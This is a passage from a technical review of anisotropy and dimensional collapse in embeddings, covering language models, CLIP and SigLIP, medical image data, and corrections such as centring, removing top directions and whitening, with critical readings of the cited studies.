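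Gao and colleagues proposed a penalty on the cosines between word vectors as a remedy. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2020) proved in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling* that the cone can still form under certain conditions despite this penalty.

### The optimiser

For each prediction, yₖ and pₖ each sum to 1 over the vocabulary, so the steps (yₖ − pₖ)h sum to zero. Under plain gradient descent, the other tokens' combined movement along −h therefore exactly balances the correct token's movement along h, and the mean output vector does not change.

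Most language models are trained with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by the recent typical size of its gradient. Suppose 1,000 rare tokens each have a gradient of 0.001 in one direction, and one common token has a gradient of 1 in the opposite direction. These gradients sum to zero, but if their sizes are steady, Adam gives every token a step of about the same size. The 1,000 rare tokens' vectors then move one way and the common token's vector moves the other, so the mean vector shifts by almost a full step.

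Felix and Tobias Stollenwerk made this argument in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025). Their modified optimiser averages the squared gradients over the vocabulary, so every token has the same divisor and the steps cancel again. This account completes the rare-token explanation, because without Adam's rescaling the mean output vector would not move. Like that explanation, however, it requires hidden vectors with a shared direction, and it describes the vocabulary table rather than the hidden vectors. With weight tying, the table also receives gradients from its use as input, and these need not cancel.

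### Outsized coordinates

The "rogue" coordinates that Timkey and van Schijndel found in *All Bark and No Bite* are another proposed cause. By the earlier formula for constant coordinates, one such coordinate among 768 gives an average cosine of 0.54 if it is 30 times the standard deviation of the others, and 0.93 if it is 100 times as large. Parupudi cites work from 2024 that found single coordinates in large language models with values in the thousands.

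In GPT-2, one coordinate has 41% of the variance, according to Parupudi. But an average cosine of 0.996 means that the total variance on the unit sphere is only 0.004, so the cone must come from the coordinates' means. Across Parupudi's 19 text encoders, the largest coordinate's share of the variance does not reliably indicate how strong the cone is. That share is 15% in Qwen2.5-7B, which has an average cosine of 0.57, and only 0.2% in the sentence encoder E5-large, which has an average cosine of 0.70. E5-large's mean vector could still be concentrated in a few coordinates, but Parupudi does not report how it is distributed.

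Outsized coordinates also need their own explanation. Puccetti and colleagues linked them to token frequency in 2022, so they may be one way frequency affects hidden vectors.

### Self-attention

*Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024), by Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, challenged the frequency explanation. They found high average cosine similarities in language models that read characters, and in transformers for speech and images, none of which has a large vocabulary full of rare words. They concluded that the transformer itself, and self-attention in particular, causes anisotropy.

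Self-attention cannot be a necessary cause, since ELMo has a cone without it and skip-gram has one without any layers at all. A newer example is Mamba, a state-space model. It reads text by updating a fixed-size state after every token:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜuₜ

where uₜ is the new input, Aₜ controls how much of the old state remains and Bₜ controls what the model adds. Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, used the final state of Mamba-130M as a sentence embedding. Sentences about cats, quantum mechanics and stock markets had an average cosine of 0.9999. Wagh and Singh suggest that Bₜ pushes new content in much the same direction for every sentence, and that this bias builds up over many tokens.

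They also tested the average of Mamba's token outputs, which pass through further layers after the state. The average cosine similarity was 0.453 for ten unrelated sentences, and they concluded that only the raw state has the problem. But on 1,500 sentence pairs from a standard similarity test, the same kind of embedding had an average cosine of 0.997. The two results are hard to reconcile, and the larger sample does not support their conclusion.

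Self-attention does not always produce a cone either. In *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers* (2024), Machina and Mercer reported that the larger Pythia language models have nearly isotropic embeddings, and attributed this to what the final normalisation layer learns. Parupudi's average cosine of 0.58 for Pythia-410M doesn't necessarily contradict them, because that is one of the smaller Pythia models and the measurement uses only the last token of each sentence. Meyer and Buys found a related pattern in Gemma 3, whose average cosine is high in most layers and drops sharply in the last, so a model can look isotropic at its output and still have a strong cone in its hidden layers.

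### Clusters inside the cone

In 2021, Xingyu Cai and colleagues found that contextual word vectors form clusters and curved surfaces, and that the vectors are much closer to isotropic within a cluster than across the whole space. This suggests that much of the cone, and of the high average cosine between vectors, comes from the positions of the clusters.

Ceccherini, Lawson and Salhan (2026), in *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation*, extended this finding to sentence embeddings, using 2,168 invoices from clients of a British accountancy firm. For one version of the invoice text, subtracting each cluster's mean from its members reduced the average cosine similarity within clusters from 0.71 to −0.015 in a small sentence encoder and from 0.94 to 0.002 in DeBERTa, a larger language model. They concluded that the clusters are locally isotropic.

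However, these near-zero values are weak evidence of isotropy, because subtracting a mean produces them almost automatically. After centring, the dot products within a cluster average zero, and the cosines usually average close to zero too, even if the variance is distributed unevenly. A random division of the invoices would probably have given similar results. Ceccherini and colleagues found that grouping invoices by accounting category worked about as well as their clusters, and interpreted this as a sign that both groupings cause the anisotropy. Testing local isotropy would require the centred spectrum of each cluster.

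The invoices are better evidence that the average cosine depends on the inputs. The small sentence encoder is all-MiniLM-L6, for which Parupudi measured an average cosine of 0.018 on a broad mixture of sentences. On the invoices, its average ranged from 0.28 without field labels such as "Vendor Name:" to 0.50 with the labels added to every invoice.

### Contrastive training of sentence encoders

SimCSE, which Tianyu Gao, Xingcheng Yao and Danqi Chen introduced in 2021, is the standard way to apply a contrastive loss to a language model. In its unsupervised form, the model encodes each sentence twice, using dropout to switch off a different random set of neurons each time. The two encodings are a positive pair, and the other sentences in the batch are negatives. In the supervised form, the positive pairs are sentences in which the first implies the second, and contradictory sentences are added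 as harder negatives.

Gao, Yao and Chen argued that contrastive training flattens the spectrum of the embeddings. The repulsive part of InfoNCE is at least the average cosine similarity divided by the temperature, so training tends to lower the sum of all the dot products between embeddings. If none of these dot products is negative, their sum is an upper bound on the largest eigenvalue of their matrix.

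However, the embeddings in that table are uncentred, and in a strong cone the largest eigenvalue mostly reflects the mean vector. The argument therefore gives good reason to expect contrastive training to reduce the cone, but it does not show that the centred spectrum becomes flatter.

*A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation* (2022) attributes repetitive text to anisotropic token vectors and adds a contrastive loss on individual tokens to make the vectors more isotropic.

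Feng and colleagues compared several training stages of Sheared-Llama-1.3B, a language model in which each token normally attends only to earlier ones. The first stage let tokens attend in both directions and trained the model to fill in hidden words. The next stage added either unsupervised SimCSE or supervised contrastive training. At each stage, they computed the average cosine similarity between randomly sampled words in every layer.

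Bidirectional attention was expected to reduce the cone effect, but it raised the average cosine similarity in all layers. The paper's conclusion states the opposite, contradicting its own results. Adding unsupervised contrastive training reduced the average cosine similarity the most, particularly in the later layers, while adding supervised contrastive training produced the highest average of all the versions.

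Contrastive training pushes apart embeddings of whole sentences, while Feng and colleagues measured the vectors of single words. Sentence embeddings can differ enough to satisfy the loss even if their word vectors share a large component, so the supervised result does not contradict the training objective. The experiment leaves open whether the supervised model's sentence embeddings also form a stronger cone.

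### Language models and sentence encoders in 2026

Parupudi's measurements allow a direct comparison of the cone with the number of directions in use. He embedded sentences from seven datasets and reported the participation ratio as a fraction of each encoder's dimensions. The table below gives that fraction multiplied by the number of dimensions. His ratios closely match his IsoScores, which implies he centred the embeddings first.

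| Encoder | Contrastive training | Average cosine | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No | 0.996 | 2 |
| RoBERTa-base | No | 0.954 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | No | 0.753 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 0.572 | 7 |
| Mistral-7B | No | 0.466 | 16 |
| E5-Mistral-7B | Yes | 0.406 | 33 |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | Yes | 0.415 | 115 |
| E5-large | Yes | 0.696 | 122 |
| BGE-large | Yes | 0.308 | 128 |
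| all-MiniLM-L6 | Yes | 0.018 | 142 |

Across all 19 encoders, the rank correlation between average cosine and participation ratio is about −0.76. Encoders that use fewer directions therefore tend to have stronger cones, as both the causal and the common-cause accounts predict.

E5-large has a strong cone and all-MiniLM-L6 has almost none, although they use similar numbers of directions. The Mistral models allow a closer comparison, because both sentence encoders started from Mistral-7B and all three models use the last token as the embedding. Between Mistral-7B and SFR-Embedding-Mistral, the participation ratio rises from about 16 to 115, but the average cosine falls only from 0.47 to 0.42. Such a small drop is difficult to explain if the number of unused directions determines the size of the cone. However, this is not a controlled experiment, since fine-tuning can change the mean as well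 as the spectrum.

Temperature may account for some of the differences between contrastive encoders. Training used a temperature of 0.01 for E5-large and 0.05 for all-MiniLM-L6. At 0.01, removing a cone barely lowers the loss, as the earlier comparison of the full cone with the full sphere showed. At 0.05, the full cone still has a loss of about 0.5, against almost zero for the full sphere. The two encoders also differ in size and training data, so comparing them cannot confirm this explanation on its own.

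Strong cones remain common in models without contrastive training. Diera and colleagues measured average cosine similarities of 0.94 to 0.98 across the layers of StarEncoder, a small code model, and 0.84 to 0.95 in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. DeBERTa's average was at least 0.93 for every version of the invoice text.

Estimates of average cosine similarity for the same model vary with the test sentences. For RoBERTa-base with averaged token vectors, Parupudi reports 0.954 and Wagh and Singh report 0.984. For vectors scaled to unit length, these values correspond to total variances of 0.046 and 0.016, which differ by a factor of almost three.

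Comparisons between models can also mislead if they use the length of the mean vector without normalising. Shravan describes GPT-OSS-120B as having about 60 times more anisotropy than Llama-3.2-1B, because their mean input vectors have lengths of 22.0 and 0.35. But the average cosine between input vectors is lower in GPT-OSS-120B, at 0.05 compared with 0.13 in Llama-3.2-1B. GPT-OSS-120B has a long mean vector because its individual input vectors are long (around 100, if their lengths are similar), not because they point in similar directions.

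## Cones in vision and image-text embeddings

Trained image encoders also produce cones, with or without a contrastive loss. Liang and colleagues measured three trained encoders and found the strongest cone in a ResNet-18 trained to classify labeled photographs. Its average cosine similarity was 0.56, compared with 0.47 for CLIP's image embeddings and 0.51 for its caption embeddings.

Training a classifier does little to remove a cone. Each class score is the dot product of the embedding with a vector for that class, plus a bias. A component shared by all embeddings adds a fixed amount to each class's score, and the biases can cancel it. But the ResNet's positive minimum cosine is less informative than CLIP's, because the ResNet's last ReLU rules out negative cosines.

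Some vision models have only a weak cone. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* reports the average cosine between hidden vectors in each layer. The average was at least 0.2 in every layer of every speech model, but it was low in all layers of ViT, a standard vision transformer. MiT, another vision transformer, was nearly isotropic. CLIP's image encoder is also a vision transformer, so this architecture does not always lead to a strong cone, although hidden vectors and final embeddings can differ.

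### CLIP's cosines and spectrum

In CLIP, two images or two captions are usually more similar than an image and a caption, as Yi and colleagues found on the same collection of captioned photographs. The average cosine between images and captions is the dot product of the two mean vectors, which follows from the figures of Liang and colleagues:

x̄ · ȳ = (‖x̄‖² + ‖ȳ‖² − gap²)/2 = (0.47 + 0.51 − 0.82²)/2 ≈ 0.15

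The two mean vectors are therefore about 72 degrees apart. Yi and colleagues report angles of 71 to 75 degrees on three image-classification datasets, with class descriptions as the texts.

They also computed the spectrum of each kind of embedding without centring. The strongest direction was essentially the mean vector and held about 50% of the total. This agrees with the average cosines, as expected for an uncentred spectrum. Fewer than ten directions held more than 1% each, so many weak directions shared much of the rest.

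Yi and colleagues compared the directions that images and captions use. For each, they took the leading directions that hold 99% of the uncentred spectrum, then computed the principal angles between the two subspaces these directions span. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. An angle of zero means the subspaces share a direction. They counted angles below about 2.6 degrees as zero and estimated that the shared space has 212 dimensions.

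An overlap of this size does not show that images and captions have a common structure. Subspaces of dimension a and b in a 512-dimensional space must share at least a + b − 512 dimensions, so even two unrelated 362-dimensional subspaces would share 212.

The overlap cannot be larger than either subspace, so it gives a lower limit on how many directions CLIP uses. Images and captions must each need at least 212 directions, and centring can remove only one of them. Zhang and colleagues found an effective dimension of only 25 for images in an untrained CLIP model. Training therefore seems to have spread the image embeddings over many more directions, while their average cosine fell from 0.72 to 0.47. This comparison combines two studies with different procedures, but the difference is large. For captions, the effective dimension was already 230 in the untrained model, so the lower limit of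 212 does not show whether training changed it.

### The double-ellipsoid account

Normalisation places every embedding on the same sphere, which obscures the shape of the encoder's output. In *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, Levi and Gilboa (2024) therefore studied CLIP's embeddings before normalisation and found two separate clouds, one of images and one of captions. After centring, the image embeddings had an average length of 7.59 with a standard deviation of only 0.44, so they lie in a thin shell. The coordinates have unequal variances and correlate with each other, which makes the shell a tilted ellipsoid.

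Neither shell is centred on the origin. The mean vector's length is 0.94 times the typical size of the shell for images and 1.03 times for captions. If r is this ratio, the average cosine should be about r²/(1 + r²), which gives 0.47 for images and 0.51 for captions. Liang and colleagues measured the same values on normalised embeddings.

The shell is unsurprising, because almost any cloud of points in a high-dimensional space has one. For a Gaussian cloud with equal variance in 512 directions, the standard deviation of the lengths would be 3.1% of their average. For CLIP's image embeddings, the figure is 5.8%, which matches a Gaussian cloud with equal variance in about 150 directions. The cone arises because the shell is offset from the origin.

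Levi and Gilboa attribute the offset to false negatives, pairs that the loss treats as unmatched even though they fit each other, such as a vague caption and a photograph from another pair. The network can reduce the resulting penalty by giving similar scores to all plausible matches, which Levi and Gilboa call semantic blurring.

When embeddings are offset from the origin, an encoder can easily blur an ambiguous input by moving its embedding towards the mean, which makes it more similar to the others on average. In their simulation, 1,000 random vectors in 512 dimensions surrounded a point about 12 units from the origin. By the same formula, two of these vectors have an average cosine of about 0.23, whereas a vector at the centre of the cloud has an average cosine of about 0.48 with the others. If the cloud were centred on the origin, no direction would be similar to all the others.

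This account predicts that embeddings of common subjects lie closer to the mean than those of unusual ones. To test this, Levi and Gilboa defined an embedding's conformity as its average cosine similarity to all the other embeddings. For both images and captions, conformity had a correlation of 0.9998 with the embedding's cosine similarity to the mean vector.

That correlation follows almost entirely from the definition. For unit vectors, the average cosine with the whole set is

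v · z̄ = ‖z̄‖ cos(v, z̄)

so the two quantities must be proportional, apart from each embedding's cosine with itself. The slope should be the length of the mean vector, about 0.69 for images and 0.71 for captions. Levi and Gilboa report slopes of 1.461 and 1.411, which are close to the reciprocals of these lengths, so they appear to have fitted the relation in reverse. Testing the prediction requires a separate measure of how common a subject is, such as its frequency in the training captions. Their examples do offer some informal support, since the photographs with high conformity show ordinary scenes and those with low conformity show distinctive people or objects.

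To test whether the offset lowers the loss, they also shifted the image embeddings towards the origin and left the caption embeddings in place. The loss fell for correctly matched pairs and rose for mismatched ones, and the total was lowest close to the original position. This difference supports the idea that hard-to-match pairs help keep the offset in place. But as in Liang and colleagues' shift experiment, a minimum near the trained position is weak evidence about what caused the offset.

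False negatives cannot be a general cause of cones. The ResNet classifier has a cone even though it was trained without negative pairs, and CLIP's encoders have stronger cones before training than after. At most, false negatives explain why contrastive training doesn't remove all of the initial offset.

### SigLIP and self-supervised image encoders

SigLIP, a newer image-text model from Google, uses a loss that classifies each image-text pair separately as matched or unmatched, instead of comparing candidates through a softmax. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports the distance between the mean image embedding and the mean text embedding in six models. On captioned photographs, the distance was 0.82 for CLIP, 0.72 for OpenCLIP (an open reproduction of CLIP) at the same size, 1.04 for SigLIP and 1.05 for its successor,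 SigLIP2.

A gap this large requires a cone because, by the earlier identity, the mean of the two encoders' average cosines must be at least a quarter of the squared gap, or 0.27 for SigLIP. Restrepo and colleagues measured the average cosine directly on everyday photographs and found 0.49 for SigLIP's images and 0.48 for CLIP's. The two image cones are therefore about equally strong, even though SigLIP's gap is wider.

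Dhimoïla and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders, networks that break each embedding down into a few directions from a large learned set. Some directions were active only for images or only for text, and a few of the strongest had nearly constant values within one modality. This is consistent with much of the cone consisting of constant directions with large values. However, the image and text means did not account for every difference between the two distributions, so the embeddings also vary in modality-specific ways.

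SigLIP2's training adds a loss that compares images with images, in the style of DINO, a family of self-supervised image encoders. Still, *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* found almost identical distributions of cosines for SigLIP and SigLIP2 on ImageNet photographs. DINO's loss has no negatives and does not directly push images apart, so the result does not show what image-to-image repulsion would do. SLIP, which adds SimCLR's loss to CLIP's, would be a better test, but the paper reports only task results for it.

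None of these studies gives an average cosine for SimCLR or DINO. Jing and colleagues' SimCLR spectrum shows lost dimensions but not the mean. Betser and colleagues report nearly Gaussian coordinates for DINO, which could occur with a strong cone or with none. It is therefore unclear whether single-encoder contrastive training removes the cone in practice, as it would if the loss reached its minimum.

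### Stronger cones on medical data

Restrepo and colleagues also tested their prediction that homogeneous collections, such as chest X-rays, form narrower cones than everyday photographs. In a trained model with fixed weights, the prediction follows from the identity for unit vectors, since less varied embeddings have a higher average cosine, and it requires no special mechanism for medical data.

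They used CLIP, SigLIP and two models trained on medical material, BioMedCLIP and MedSigLIP, with four medical and four general datasets. They reported the length of the mean vector. For images, the table gives the square of this length, which is the average cosine.

| Images | CLIP | SigLIP | BioMedCLIP | MedSigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR) | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
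| Retinas (BRSET) | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Retinas, portable camera (mBRSET) | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Everyday photographs (COCO-QA) | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| News and social media (Fakeddit) | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Food (Recipes5k) | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Indoor scenes (DAQUAR) | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

In CLIP, SigLIP and BioMedCLIP, every medical dataset has a higher average cosine similarity than every general one, for both images and text. The same effect appears on a smaller scale among the general datasets, where indoor scenes form a much stronger cone than everyday photographs.

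Restrepo and colleagues describe the difference as consistent across models, but MedSigLIP is an exception. Its average cosine is higher for indoor scenes than for chest X-rays or retinal images, probably because it learned in training to distinguish medical images that a general model embeds similarly. But medical training does not reliably weaken the cone. BioMedCLIP has a stronger cone than CLIP on everyday photographs, and MedSigLIP's average cosine for the skin-lesion texts is 0.94, compared with 0.65 for SigLIP.

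Some of the medical text cones probably reflect repetitive wording. The skin and retina datasets have no written reports, so their texts are sentences made from patient and image data. Wording also affects general text. CLIP's average cosine similarity is 0.73 for the COCO-QA questions, while Liang and colleagues found 0.51 for captions of photographs from the same source.

An earlier study, *Multimodal Deep Learning for Low-Resource Settings* (Restrepo, Wu and colleagues, 2024), gives weaker support for the argument. It states that medical data have lower variance in CLIP, but its figures are mixed. The variance for skin-lesion texts was 0.0056, higher than the 0.003 for COCO-QA questions. The later paper also suggests that medical training confines embeddings to fewer dimensions, but it reports no spectra, so this remains untested.

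### Which explanations carry over from language

Word frequency cannot explain cones in image encoders, which have no vocabulary. The explanations based on rare tokens and the Adam optimiser also do not apply to CLIP's text encoder, because they require a softmax over the vocabulary, which CLIP's loss does not have.

Like language models, CLIP has a few outsized coordinates. Levi and Gilboa found that these account for most of CLIP's offset, and that two of them were enough to separate every image from every caption in their data. In both kinds of model, the outsized coordinates show where the mean is concentrated but not why it arose.

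The skip-gram explanation may apply to SigLIP, though not to CLIP. Both skip-gram and SigLIP classify pairs one at a time, so adding a constant to every similarity changes the loss. Most pairs are unmatched, which favours low similarities overall, and moving the image and text means apart lowers them all. SigLIP's gap is wider than CLIP's, which fits this explanation. However, SigLIP's loss includes a learned bias that can add the constant without moving the means, and the two models differ in other ways.

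Averaging can strengthen a cone in both language and vision. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, model each token's vector as a shared vector μ plus independent noise. Averaging n tokens keeps μ and shrinks the noise, so the expected cosine between two averages is about

1 / (1 + ρ/n)

where ρ is the noise's average squared length divided by that of μ. If single tokens have an average cosine of 0.5, then ρ is 1, and averages over ten tokens have a cosine of about 0.91. A ResNet similarly averages over positions in an image, but nearby positions resemble each other, so less of the variation cancels.

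In CLIP, Mitra and Kumar found that caption length explained 21% of the variation in similarity when the embedding came from the end marker, but less than 1% when they averaged the tokens. They attribute the small effect of length under averaging to a weaker cone in CLIP than in language models such as Mistral-7B. They say this weaker cone makes ρ small, but in their formula a small ρ means a strong cone. They did not measure the cone directly, and the available averages do not support their comparison. The average is 0.51 for CLIP's captions and 0.47 for Mistral-7B, though Parupudi measured the Mistral-7B figure on other sentences.

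## What collapse and cones cost, and what correcting them does

Dimensional collapse can lower accuracy, because a classifier cannot use a distinction that the embeddings no longer contain. A cone instead raises the cosines between embeddings and compresses their range, often without changing which embeddings are closest to each other.

### Effective rank and accuracy

Garrido and colleagues tested how well RankMe, their version of effective rank, indicates accuracy. They trained 110 models on ImageNet with five methods, including SimCLR, and varied settings such as the temperature and the learning rate. They computed each model's RankMe on the projector's output and measured the accuracy of linear classifiers on the representation, using ImageNet and ten other datasets.

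Within each method, models with a higher effective rank were generally more accurate. One reason to expect this is that a linear classifier's scores for a set of inputs form a matrix whose rank is at most one more than the rank of the input matrix, so very low rank limits how many classes the classifier can separate. The limit stops mattering once the rank exceeds the number of classes.

High rank is therefore necessary for good accuracy but not sufficient. On a dataset of car models, the best run of one method did not have the highest rank. On satellite images, all the models were about equally accurate, so rank predicted little. Some failed runs had full rank but poor accuracy, which is unsurprising because random vectors also have full rank. The correlations above 0.99 that Garrido and colleagues report are between a model's rank on ImageNet and its rank on other datasets, not between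 rank and accuracy.

RankMe is more useful for choosing training settings without labels. In nine searches, choosing the setting with the highest RankMe instead of using labels to find the best one lowered ImageNet accuracy, measured on the projector's output, by 0.3 points on average and 1.3 points at most. On the other datasets, the average loss was 0.2 points, but the loss in one search was 3 points.

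These comparisons do not isolate the effect of rank, because changing the temperature or the learning rate also changes much else about a network. When Manna and colleagues imposed a collapse directly, by fixing coordinates at zero, accuracy fell only slightly.

### When losing dimensions helps

Losing dimensions that contain mostly noise can help. Suppose that two views of an image have identical values in ten directions, each with variance 1 across images, and independent noise with variance 0.1 in each of the other 502. The cosine between the two views is then about 10/(10 + 50.2), or 0.17. Cosines between unrelated images average zero with a standard deviation of 0.064, so roughly one unrelated image in 200 is more similar to the first view than the second view is. In a collection of 10,000 images, about 50 would rank above the correct match.

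If the network drops the 502 noisy directions, the two views become identical and the correct match ranks first. But the participation ratio falls from 241 to 10, so the worse embeddings would score much higher on a measure of rank.

Augmentation tends to weaken such directions, but it can also weaken features that a later task needs, such as an image's rotation. Whether a lost dimension was noise depends on the task.

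### What a shared offset does to thresholds and rankings

Many applications compare a cosine with a fixed threshold, for example to flag duplicate documents. A cone makes such thresholds unreliable. In the full cone described earlier, the cosine between two embeddings is 0.5625 + 0.4375r, where r is the cosine between the parts that vary. A related pair with r = 0.3 has a cosine of 0.69, and an unrelated pair with r = 0 has a cosine of 0.56. Without the offset, a threshold of 0.25 would separate these pairs, but in the cone both pairs exceed it.

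The right similarity threshold also depends on the data. With CLIP, a threshold of 0.9 might identify near-duplicates among everyday photographs, but it would accept most pairs of the chest X-rays that Restrepo and colleagues used, because the average cosine similarity between pairs is 0.94.

Rankings are less sensitive to an offset. Take a query (1, 0, 0) and two candidates, A = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and B = (0.6, −0.8, 0), and add the same vector to all three:

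| Vector added | Cosine with A | Cosine with B | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.60 | A |
| (0, 0, 2) | 0.96 | 0.92 | A |
| (0, 2, 0) | 0.99 | 1.00 | B |

A and B have the same value in the third coordinate, so an offset there raises both cosines and preserves their order. They differ in the second coordinate, so an offset there changes their lengths and directions by different amounts and makes B parallel to the query.

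An offset also changes rankings if only some of the candidates have it. CLIP usually places images closer to each other than to captions, so searching a collection of images and captions with an image tends to rank unrelated images above matching captions.

Even when the order stays the same, the margin between the top two scores shrinks. In the second row of the table, A and B differ by 0.04 instead of 0.20. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* measures stability by this margin, since the top two results can swap places when an error changes the difference between their scores by more than the margin. Errors of a fixed size, such as those from rounding stored embeddings, are therefore more likely to swap results in a strong cone.

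### Centring, removing directions and whitening

All three common corrections work on finished embeddings, without retraining the network.

Centring subtracts the mean embedding, estimated from a sample, from each embedding. Users then usually rescale the results to length 1. This removes most of the cone but does not fix dimensional collapse. The sample must resemble the data in use, because the mean embedding of everyday photographs will not centre embeddings of chest X-rays.

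Removing top directions, the method that Mu and Viswanath called all-but-the-top, starts with centring. It then finds the D directions with the most variance, u₁ to u_D, and subtracts each embedding's component along them:

z′ = (z − z̄) − Σₖ [uₖ · (z − z̄)] uₖ

This lowers the exact rank by D but can make the remaining spectrum much more even. In the earlier example with 90% of the variance in one direction and 0.1% in each of a hundred others, removing the top direction raises the participation ratio from 1.2 to 100.

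Whitening also starts with centring. It then rotates the embeddings onto the directions of the spectrum and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation:

z′ = Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀ (z − z̄)

The columns of U are the directions, and the diagonal matrix Λ contains the variance along each one. The four points near a slanting line, (1, 2), (2, 1), (4, 5) and (5, 4), had variances of 4.5 and 0.5 along these directions. Whitening moves them to the corners of a square, (−1, −1), (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (1, 1), with a variance of 1 in both directions.

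| Correction | Effect on the cone | Effect on the spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| Centring | Removes most of it | None before rescaling |
| Removing top directions | Removes most of it | Deletes the strongest directions and can even out the rest |
| Whitening | Removes most of it | Makes all nonzero variances equal |

None of these methods can recover information that the encoder has discarded. Whitening would divide by zero in a direction with no variance, and it magnifies a direction with very little variance even if that variance is noise. A linear classifier with a bias can compensate for an offset and for unequal variances, so the corrections matter most when an application uses cosine similarities directly.

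### Removing directions from text encoders

Parupudi tested removing top directions on 19 text encoders and seven datasets of sentence pairs. He scored the results by the Spearman correlation between the pairs' cosines and their labels for similarity, paraphrase or inference, which is 1 when both rank the pairs in the same order. He called an encoder crowded if a single coordinate held more than 1% of its variance. Nine were crowded, most of them language models without contrastive training.

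| | Nine crowded encoders |
|---|---|
| Original embeddings | 0.324 |
| One direction removed | 0.364 |
| Ten directions removed | 0.417 |

For the other ten encoders, the mean correlation was 0.602, and removing ten directions lowered it by 0.014. Their strongest directions evidently contained useful information.

Changing the similarity measure also helped the crowded encoders. Comparing the rank order of two embeddings' coordinates, so that one huge coordinate counts only as the largest, raised the mean correlation by 0.053. Removing the ten strongest directions raised it by 0.093 and removed 87% of the best alternative measure's advantage over cosine, whereas removing ten random directions removed only 10%. If Parupudi centred the embeddings in both cases, as all-but-the-top prescribes, most of this reduction must come from removing the strong directions, not the mean.

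Other results in the study also suggest that the uneven spectrum did more damage than the cone. The advantage of alternative measures over cosine had a linear correlation of 0.95 with the largest coordinate's share of the variance, but only 0.69 with the average cosine. The difference was smaller for rank correlations, because GPT-2, an extreme case, strongly influences the linear ones. E5-large is clearer evidence that a strong cone can leave rankings almost intact. It has a strong cone but is one of the ten encoders that were not crowded, and for those ten the best alternative beat cosine by only 0.001 on average.

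### Widening and narrowing CLIP's gap

In CLIP, moving the image and text means changes both the modality gap and the cones. Using the same kind of shift as in their test of the loss, Liang and colleagues measured how accurately CLIP classified images by comparing them with written class names. For each dataset they report the shift that worked best:

| Dataset | Original accuracy | Best accuracy | Change in gap |
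|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 90.1% | 90.8% | Wider |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 66.6% | 67.4% | Narrower |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 54.1% | 56.5% | Narrower |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 53.9% | 54.0% | Wider |
| HatefulMemes | 58.0% | 58.1% | Wider |

Choosing the best of many shifts makes some improvement likely by chance, so the gains of 0.1 points are weak evidence that shifting helps. Only the result on satellite images improved by more than a point. The best direction varied between datasets, which is evidence against a general rule that a smaller gap is better.

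They also measured how often CLIP matched photographs of faces to crime-related or non-human labels. Widening the gap from 0.82 to 0.97 reduced the rate for all seven racial groups in the dataset, for example from 15.7% to 13.7% for white faces and from 6.3% to 5.2% for Middle Eastern faces. Overall accuracy fell by less than 0.1 points. However, a very wide gap increased the non-human labels, and a very narrow one increased the crime-related labels.

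### Training on captions and testing on images

A gap between image and text embeddings matters much more when a system has to use them interchangeably. Zhang and colleagues trained a caption generator without any images, teaching it to reproduce captions from their CLIP embeddings. They then tested whether it could describe photographs by giving it image embeddings instead.

They tried two changes, subtracting its own mean from each kind of embedding, which closes the gap, and adding random noise to the text embeddings during training. The table gives the results in CIDEr, which measures overlap with human captions and gives more weight to informative phrases.

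| | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Without centring | 13.0 | 87.6 |
| With centring | 25.2 | 93.3 |

Noise made a far larger difference than centring. Without noise, the generator learns only from the embeddings of real captions, and an image embedding falls outside the region they occupy even after centring, because individual images still differ from their captions. Noise makes the generator less sensitive to these differences. Centring added 5.7 points when noise was already used, and the combined method scored only 1.5 points higher than CapDec, an earlier system that used noise without centring and scored 91.8.

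Centring mattered more in the reverse task, generating images from text after training on images alone. Zhang and colleagues measured the results with FID, a distance between generated and real images, where lower is better. FID was 29.8 with neither centring nor noise, 21.7 with centring alone, 19.8 with noise alone and 19.6 with both.

In these experiments, the harm comes from the difference between the image and caption mean vectors, not from the cone itself. If the two means were the same, the generator could learn to ignore them.

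### Robustness to noise

Chowers and colleagues argue that closing the gap makes rankings more robust even when it does not change them. Their proof assumes the gap is perpendicular to every difference between captions. Moving all the captions along the gap then changes each caption's squared distance from an image by the same amount, so the nearest caption stays the same.

To see why robustness improves, consider an image y and two captions x₁ and x₂ of equal length, with positions measured from the captions' midpoint. The image is closer to x₁ if (x₁ − x₂) · y is positive. Independent noise of variance σ² in each coordinate of the captions adds an error to this quantity with variance

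2σ²‖y‖²

Closing the gap shortens y without changing (x₁ − x₂) · y, so the same noise is less likely to reverse the result. CLIP's image embeddings have a total variance of 0.53, and the squared gap is 0.67. If the gap were exactly perpendicular, closing it would reduce ‖y‖² from about 1.20 to 0.53 and the typical error by about a third.

In trained models the gap is only roughly perpendicular to the directions in which the captions vary, so Chowers and colleagues compute those directions, remove the gap's components along them, and move the captions by what remains. In tests on image classification and multiple-choice questions about images, this left accuracy without noise unchanged and made the answers more stable when the researchers added random noise to the text embeddings.

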